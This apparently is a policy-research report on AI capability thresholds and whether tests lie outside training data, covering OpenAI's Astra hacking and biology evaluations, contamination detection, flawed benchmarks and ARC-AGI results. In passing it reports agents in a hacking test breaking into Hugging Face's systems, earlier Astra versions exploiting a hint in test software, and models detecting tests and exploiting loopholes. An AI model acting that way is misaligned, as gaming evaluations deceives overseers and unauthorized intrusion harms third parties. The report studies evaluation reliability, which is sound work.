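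Part of the urgency came from another event, in which agents running a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

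OpenAI published the test results on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and gave more detail two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. It earns partial credit for up to sixteen intermediate steps, so eight steps would earn 50%, and full credit if it runs code of its choice.

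OpenAI treated the perfect score with caution. In one task, Astra received the details of a flaw from 2023 but failed to exploit it. It then got in by recalling a different flaw, from 2024. The old version of V8 in the test presumably still contained the 2024 flaw, which an up-to-date browser would not have. The score therefore overstated what Astra could do to a current, well-defended system, which is what the threshold concerns.

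OpenAI built a new version of the test to "better assess generalization", using 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol did, while using much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The 20 flaws were certainly held out, but it is less clear whether they were out of distribution. They belong to the same program as the 41 old ones, and Astra's training data probably included a lot about V8 and how people attack it. The two unreported flaws are better evidence of new ability than the score, because Astra had no description or patch to start from.

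OpenAI's experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it chained together previously unknown flaws so that just opening a web page file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded from all these results that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

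The decision was probably right, but applying the definition took judgment. The definition refers to "many" systems and flaws of "all severity levels", while the published account describes the attacks on one browser and one operating system in the most detail. OpenAI had not set how many systems count as "many". A company more anxious to avoid the label could have responded to the same results by asking for further tests.

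OpenAI also judged the danger of a different version from the one most people can use. The published hacking scores come from a version with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, and the ordinary version refuses much more. Testing the less restricted version is sensible for a threshold, since someone who steals the model or a clever user might get around the refusals.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's framework required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access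 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and conceded that this would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

### Cut-offs on unpublished biology data

Astra's biology tests come closer to a numerical generalization threshold than the hacking tests do. To check for the Critical level, OpenAI asked the model to predict results it had not seen from four sets of laboratory measurements. Three of the four tests were new and used unpublished data. OpenAI set a preliminary cut-off for each test and consulted 14 outside experts for the three new ones.

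| What the model predicts | Cut-off | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell, used in gene therapy, will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single mutations change the activity of a human protein, SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear next as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

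When possible, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra without the usual refusals, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. The table shows the better of the two results. Astra did not reach any of the cut-offs, and it did no better than Sol on the virus-shell test.

The same model was therefore Critical at hacking but well short of Critical at biology. Its ability to handle new problems had grown a lot in hacking but rather little in biology. A single score for generalization would have averaged the two, and might have led to safeguards that were too weak for hacking or too strict for biology.

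The tests also vary in how new their problems are. For SHP2, the model is given measurements for about half of the mutations and predicts the rest, so it is filling gaps in data it already has. Because SHP2 is a well-studied protein, OpenAI left the best-known mutations out of the questions. The bat coronaviruses are a stronger test of unfamiliar material because they were previously uncharacterized, though the model could still draw on what has been written about their relatives.

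Models can still find hints in tests that use unpublished data. OpenAI retired an older test in which the model had to pick, from groups of five proteins, those that would bind to a target. Testers hadn't told the model that each group contained exactly one such protein, but some earlier versions of Astra worked it out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". The finished model still scored zero, against a cut-off of 30%.

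OpenAI describes all these cut-offs as indicative and calls the new ones difficult to set. A model that crossed one would not automatically be classified as Critical, because people make that decision using the cut-offs as a guide. OpenAI also expects to change them as it learns more. That is reasonable for a young science, but it would be awkward in a law, because developers need to know in advance what will count.

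### How precise the thresholds are

Companies disagree about how exact thresholds should be. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while research on these risks is at an early stage. But companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the framework gave no details of the capability tests and had not yet specified how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI worked out much of that response in August 2026, when it already had such a model. It has since promised to revise the framework.

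*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified the level of ability at which it would pause development. Even a company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored only 52%. The grades are for written policies, some of which have since changed, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

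The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, says that models increasingly detect when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Wording a threshold more exactly, even with a number, would not fix this, because companies would still rely on such tests to tell whether a model had crossed it.

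Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally lack a systematic way to identify unknown risks. This is the one gap they list that a generalization trigger would address. A company could address it more directly by paying outside experts to look for abilities that nobody has listed.

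## Can anyone show that a test lies outside a model's training data?

OpenAI knew that the 20 new browser flaws in its hacking test were held out from Astra's training. To show that they were also out of distribution, OpenAI would have had to compare them with all of Astra's training data. For a leading model, that includes much of the public internet, text that other models wrote, and thousands of reinforcement learning tasks.

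Researchers used to avoid this difficulty by splitting one data set in two, training on one part and testing on the other. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that whoever designed the test generally specified both parts. Now a developer chooses the training data and often keeps it secret, while someone else writes the test and often publishes it. A web crawler may then collect the test for training data, or the test may draw on older public material, such as Wikipedia, that the model was already trained on. Developers may also store the questions that testers send through their services and train on them later.

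Deleting a test from the training data doesn't remove everything that gives away its answers. People quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other data sets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Even a benchmark with restricted access can reach a model through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that tests can also leak through paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data (text that a model wrote). For example, an older model that saw a test question might later write a million practice problems for a new model. Some of those problems may closely resemble the question, even if nothing in the new model's training data mentions the test.

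Reinforcement learning makes the boundary even harder to draw, because a training task can be a program that generates unlimited new problems, which leaves no complete list of examples to compare a test with. If the program can produce sums of any length, a particular fifteen-digit sum arguably belongs to the training distribution even if the program never generated it during training.

### Nearly every new point is an extrapolation

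Geometry seems to offer a cleaner definition. A list of numbers describing a training example can be treated as a point in space. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest region, without dents or holes, that contains all these points. A new point is an interpolation if it falls inside the hull and an extrapolation if it falls outside. If "out of distribution" meant "outside the hull", a regulator could calculate whether a test qualified.

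Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed why this fails when each example needs many numbers to describe it. They cite a theorem about N training points scattered evenly in a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point from the same ball almost surely falls outside the hull if

N < 2^(d/2) ÷ d

With 100 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 11 trillion. With 200, it is about 6 × 10²⁷, far more examples than any developer could collect. Numerical descriptions of text usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The theorem is exact only in the limit, but it gives an idea of the scale.

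A point lies outside the hull if it sticks out in even one direction, and more dimensions give it more directions to do so. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a flat disc's area, but more than 99% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume.

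Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real pictures. They used a trained network to turn each picture into 512 numbers, then picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers per picture, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 numbers, only 1% did, even though the test pictures were ordinary held-out pictures from the same collection.

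A rule based on the convex hull would therefore treat almost any test as out of distribution, including one that a model could pass with very little generalization. The result would also depend on how many numbers the tester used to describe each example. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a very poor guide to how well a model will do, and hope for better geometric definitions. Without one, someone has to decide which differences between a test and the training data matter, then look for training examples that are similar in those respects.

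### Searching the training data

The most common check looks for text that appears in both the test and the training data. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. This finds copies but misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. For example, it would not match "347 + 286" in a test to the same sum written out in words in the training data. It also raises false alarms, since the matching text may just be the alphabet written out as a list.

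Embedding similarity is meant to catch what word matching misses. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then looks for training examples whose embeddings are close to those of the test questions. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of small language models, used both methods. It searched the pretraining data for shared five-word sequences, giving more weight to rarer ones, and searched the fine-tuning data with embeddings. It counted an example as contaminated only if the example matched a test question in both its meaning and what it tested.

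In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search on the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They then used other models to judge whether the closest matches to the test problems were "semantic duplicates", meaning that someone who learned to solve the training example could also solve the test problem. They found at least one duplicate for every test problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

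Olmo's developers had already filtered their data for overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the duplicates they had found through filters that several companies have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The developers' filtering had missed even exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, was in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data, an error the developers have since fixed.

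Embedding searches also need a good judge to check the matches, because two texts can share a topic without sharing a solution. The closest match was a true duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the overlap. The true overlap is probably higher than the search found, because the judging model missed some duplicates and 99% of the pretraining data was not searched.

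But some of these duplicates are hardly leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained such a function, which a programmer who had never heard of MBPP could easily have written. IronLLM's developers exclude related examples that someone constructed independently, which makes sense when checking whether a test leaked. But a generalization threshold depends on whether the model had already seen how to solve the problem, so an independently written solution matters as much as a leaked one.

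### Questioning the model and checking dates

An outsider without access to the training data can look for signs that a model has memorized the test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues review several methods. A tester can give the model the start of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns the question's unusual words a higher probability than expected for text it wasn't trained on. The tester can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders, since a model that wasn't trained on the published file should not favor that order.

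Some test files also include a unique code, known as a canary string, so that developers can filter them out of their training data. A model that can recite the code has probably seen the file. But copies of the questions often lack the code, and a model might learn the code from a page that doesn't contain the questions.

A model that recites a test has almost certainly seen it, but failure to recite it proves little, because models don't memorize everything they learn from and a developer can train a model not to reveal its training data. Contamination is particularly hard to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning weakens the signs of memorization that detection methods rely on, and that most of these methods do little better than chance when a developer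 trains a finished reasoning model on test questions with worked answers. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason why methods designed for earlier training stages miss questions used in reinforcement learning. Those stages train a model to assign higher probability to its training text, which leaves traces in its word probabilities, while reinforcement learning rewards successful answers.

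Release dates are easier to check. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved all ten CodeForces problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a newer set, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. A question written after a model's training data ended can't have leaked into that data. That protection lasts only until the developer trains the next model, and changing the questions makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. A new question may also rework old material or, as with LiveCodeBench, need only familiar techniques.

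### Tracing an answer to its sources

Influence tracing asks which training documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer. The exact method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation:

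influence of document x on an answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f measures the probability the model assigns to the answer, and ∇f is the direction of parameter change that raises f fastest. L(x) is the model's error on the document, so −∇L(x) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ corrects for some parameters being able to change more than others without worsening the model's fit to the rest of its data. A document has a large positive influence if training on it pushes the model toward the answer.

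Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They contained the answer to two of the mathematical questions for the smaller model and none for the larger.

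Answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but they had little influence. The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation with other numbers, often in computer code. For the larger model, a document that explained how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others.

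So the models had generalized, since they applied a method instead of simply looking up the answers. But the method was in the training data. Whether that counts as out-of-distribution generalization depends on whether the definition requires a new method or only a new problem, and influence tracing can't settle that. A regulator can use it, though, to find out whether a model relied on stored answers or on worked methods, which no overlap count can show.

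Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, because ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining itself, and they left out the fine-tuning data. The most influential documents may have been rare ones outside the sample. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but describe their results as evidence and not proof. The questions were also much easier than anything a regulator would want to test today, and the method requires access to both the model's parameters and its training data.

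### What a fresh test can reveal

Anyone who can write good questions can also build a new test that matches the old one and compare models' scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized it.

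The best models of 2024 did about equally well on both tests. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to manage without the leaked answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Even models that had clearly memorized something could reason. Microsoft's small Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

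The size of the drop can give a rough estimate of how much of a test leaked. Suppose that a model scores 80% on a public test and 62% on a fresh one that matches it. Let c be the share of public questions that leaked, and assume that the model always solves those and solves 62% of the others. Then:

0.80 = c + (1 − c) × 0.62

c = (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

If the two tests are equally hard, about 47% of the public questions leaked. If the fresh test is a little harder, and the model would have scored 70% on the public one without any leaks, the estimate falls to (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 33%. If the model would have scored 80% on the public test without leaks, nothing leaked and the whole gap comes from the difference in difficulty. If the fresh test is easier, and the model would have scored only 55% on the public one without leaks, the estimate rises to 56%.

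The estimate of how many questions leaked also depends on how hard those questions were. Easy questions may leak more often, and Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems. If the model would have solved 75% of the leaked questions without help, each leak adds less to its score, and 72% of the questions must have leaked to produce the same 18-point gain. With only 200 fresh questions, the 62% score could also easily be off by seven points either way by chance, which alone gives estimates of the leaked share from about 36% to 55%.

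Zhang, Da and colleagues tried to make their new problems as hard as the old ones in GSM8k. They matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, because large numbers are harder for models. Given 15 minutes on each set, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder. People who tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models from before GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

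This is much harder for a test of advanced virology, where few people can solve the questions and an expert may need a day for each. Comparing old models' scores doesn't help either if they are close to zero on both versions. But a regulator doesn't need to know c to apply a threshold. The 62% is a better estimate of how the model would do on new questions of that kind, whatever the reason for the higher public score. The regulator still has to know how hard the fresh questions are, since a cut-off of 65% on one set may be equivalent to 60% on another.

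### Practice at the same kind of question

A fresh test can expose leaked answers, but it won't necessarily expose training aimed at the test's style. A student who has seen the exam paper will do badly on a new paper. A student who has worked through hundreds of similar papers will do well on both, and may still struggle with the subject when the questions take another form. Comparing three scores helps to separate these cases:

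| What the training data contained | Score on the leaked or copied questions | Score on fresh questions in the same style | Score on a different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to some test questions | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Practice that taught the test's style | Rises | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Practice that taught the wider ability | Rises | Rises | Rises |

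Spiesberger and colleagues found examples of all three. They split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on one half or on rewritten versions of it, and tested the model on both halves. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised its score by 17 points on the half it had seen and only 2 points on the other half, which is the pattern leaked answers would produce. With MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, the score rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, but the score on a separate set of detective puzzles hardly changed. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised the scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points and raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

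The MuSR result is less clear than it looks because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would give about 24%. The puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. The effect also varied by benchmark. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores.

In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues found that adding a fairly small number of rewritten MuSR questions to ordinary fine-tuning data raised scores. They added four rewrites of each original question per 10,000 examples, which was their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally for MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR questions they had not been trained on than the same models fine-tuned without the rewrites. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the uncontaminated version getting worse. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples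 is also very different from training a frontier model on trillions of words.

In the worked example, a model that had practiced the style would also score higher on the fresh test, so the gap that exposed the leaks would shrink or disappear. Its score would still be evidence that it can do that kind of task, which may be enough for safety purposes if the task is hacking. Developers may want to bring every common task into the training distribution, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. But the score would be weak evidence about abilities that nobody had trained or tested. Measuring those abilities requires tests designed around novelty, which change the kind of task as well as the question.

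### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Leaks and faulty questions can occur in the same test, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks. Its 500 tasks come from public Python projects. For each task, the model receives a problem report and the code as it was at the time, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised others to do the same.

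Contamination was one reason. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task: a version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to draw out details, while another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's identification code alone. These results show that some tasks leaked into training data but not how many, so nobody could use them to correct the scores.

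The other reason was that many of the hidden tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests often required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The name would be available only to a model that had been trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled in its written reasoning a required setting from the release notes of Django, the software it was fixing.

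About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. If no model could solve them fairly, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A score above 84% would then have indicated contamination more than skill. A legal threshold of 85% on this benchmark would have applied to models that had memorized the fixes, but not to more skilled models that hadn't.

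OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI later estimated in an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so the faults could raise or lower a score.

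Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad benchmark, but it doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The organization acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models because developers can optimize for particular benchmarks.

### Who could check

For most models, only the developer can currently show that a test lies outside the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found in 2024 that nine of 30 leading models came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and overlap figures. Disclosure has generally worsened since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades large developers out of 100,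 the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data were among the subjects on which companies revealed least.

The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is nearly useless for showing that a test lies outside a model's training data. It is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers three bands for reporting the total amount of text, the highest being anything above 10 trillion tokens. Developers must name large public data sets and the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content taken. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data and describe the models that produced it. They don't have to list individual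 works or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. A tester could learn, for example, that the training data included content from a code-sharing site, but not whether it included a particular test posted there.

Companies often disclose even less than the template asks for. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody could tell which pages the model had seen. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. It gave the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small European developer,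 got an A+ for both, so better disclosure is possible, at least for companies with less to hide from competitors.

An outside evaluator would need to search the full text from every stage of training, including synthetic data and the conversations and worked answers used in fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the evaluator would need the tasks and the programs that generate them. Dates would help show which data each model was trained on. Influence tracing would also require the model's parameters and a lot of computing power. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues warn that even developers may not keep good records of the data used in each stage.

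Developers don't want to hand over their training data, and evaluators who hand over test questions can no longer be sure that the questions will stay out of the next model. An evaluator could search the training data on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has warned that outside evaluators already struggle to get access and that tighter security will make it harder. It advises benchmark builders to keep some questions private and measure the gap between scores on the public and private questions, which doesn't require the training data. Amodei's proposal to have outside evaluators work inside companies could solve the access problem if a law gave them the right to search training data as well as test models.

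Even a complete search of the training data could only show that they contain nothing similar to the test by some chosen standard. A law would have to set that standard, for example by specifying whether an independently written solution to the same problem counts. Developers usually deny that a test leaked into the training data, because a leak makes a good score less impressive. But if a high score on unfamiliar problems brought stricter duties, a developer could escape them by claiming that the problems had been in its training data, and outsiders would find the claim very hard to refute. A regulator could reasonably refuse to discount a score unless the developer let an independent evaluator search the data.

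## How is performance on unfamiliar problems measured, and how well do current models do?

Outsiders can seldom search a leading model's training data, so researchers look for other ways to make sure a test is new to the model. Some train small models themselves, so they know everything the models have seen. Others change familiar problems, write new puzzles, or give models unsolved problems. The leading models of late 2026 do very well on new puzzles and have solved famous open problems, but they do much worse at work that is hard to grade.

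### Small models with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Their models learned two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the result.

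The models got 100% of the problems completely right when the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data. They got 0.01% right when they had practiced both operations but had never seen the second one applied twice, and none right when the test used an operation missing from the training data. A person would also have failed that last test, since nothing in training showed what the missing operation did. The 0.01% result is more informative because the models had already practiced everything the problem required.

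The results also depended on whether success required correct reasoning or only a correct answer. The two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer but never wrote the right steps.

Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to reach the familiar length. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 14 billion parameters, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

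They support this conclusion with a formula for the largest error to expect on a test:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + a small allowance for chance

B is the largest possible error, and the distance runs from 0, when training and test problems have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. Four-letter and five-letter strings don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and the formula limits the error only to about 2B, twice the largest possible error. A model that fails on unfamiliar problems and a model that has learned the right rule would both meet that limit, so the formula can't be used to predict failure.

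Two papers from 2026 found conditions under which small models do succeed. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, considered a model that has learned single steps but has never seen the long task that combines them. They proved that

error on the whole task ≤ (B × k ÷ log 2) × (sum of the errors on the steps)

where k is the number of tokens in each step. The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. A model that picks a wrong token must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least log 2 to its error on that token. Its average error over the k tokens of the step is then at least log 2 ÷ k. So if a model's average error on a step is small, it must rarely make a mistake there. With one token per step and an average error of 0.001, it goes wrong at most 0.14% of the time.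 A task of 40 such steps would then contain a mistake at most about 5.8% of the time, even if the model had never seen a task that long.

In one set of experiments, models trained on short chains of steps could solve longer ones, while models trained without intermediate steps could not. Keeping an explicit record of its progress was crucial to the model's success. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a similar result with reinforcement learning. A small model learned to follow a chain of 12 items from examples that needed at most four steps, then generalized to examples that needed up to eleven. The paper's theory requires the training data to include enough easy examples.

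These results are compatible with the "mirage". Liang and colleagues assume that each step resembles the training data even though the whole task doesn't, and their formula adds a penalty term when the steps differ too. The models in the earlier experiment were never trained on examples where the second operation follows itself, so that step was probably unfamiliar. A model's ability to combine skills it already has seems to depend a good deal on how it was trained on them.

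Most of these experiments use artificial tasks, although Liang and colleagues also found support for their theory on the school mathematics problems in GSM8k. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not capture the richness of ordinary language. A leading model has also seen so many kinds of problem that few combinations are as unfamiliar to it as a double shift was to the models they tested. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model could quickly learn an unseen combination once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Regulators should therefore be careful about being reassured when a model fails an unfamiliar task, because anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to remove the failure with few examples.

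### Harder versions of known problems

A researcher who can't control the training data can still change a kind of problem the model handles well. OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three kinds of change. An exploratory problem is a harder case of a familiar kind, such as a ten-digit sum for a model trained on six-digit ones. A compositional problem combines skills the model learned separately. A transformative problem requires a different method from the one the model learned. For example, a model that adds numbers one at a time could total the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that way, but it is much quicker to group them into 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001.

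Sun and colleagues fine-tuned open models on practice problems and tested them on three kinds of problem. The practice clearly helped with exploratory problems, helped less with compositional ones and hardly helped with transformative ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a failure to "integrate or adapt learned skills". They also cite work in which adding irrelevant phrases or changing the notation greatly lowered models' scores.

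The main weakness of this method is that harder problems are usually longer, and a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model solves 90% of ten-step problems. If its mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, it should solve 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of hundred-step problems. Length alone would then explain a drop from 90% to 35%, and only a much larger drop, such as to 5%, would be evidence of trouble with unfamiliar problems.

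The addition results from Barman and colleagues pass this check. If the few mistakes their small model made within its training range were random, it should have got more than 80% of ten-digit sums right, but it got none right.

Results from altered problems also go out of date quickly, because developers can generate the same kinds of variants and train models on them. The models in the OMEGA experiments were small and are now old. Given the mathematics that AI produced in 2026, leading models are unlikely to still have much trouble combining known methods.

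### Puzzles built to be new

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's benchmark, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. The puzzles require almost no factual knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to old puzzles should help little.

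According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This is often summarized as a human score of 100%, but it doesn't mean an average person can solve every puzzle, because a puzzle still counts as solvable if ten people try it and only two succeed.

The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold. These systems had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four L4 chips, modest hardware by AI data center standards. It used a compressed version of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the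 model independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another process inspected and revised their answers.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore to work out both, then plan a series of moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize also counts the actions each player needs, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

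The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% with one kind of supporting software and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Results published | Standard software | Software adapted to the model |
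|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |

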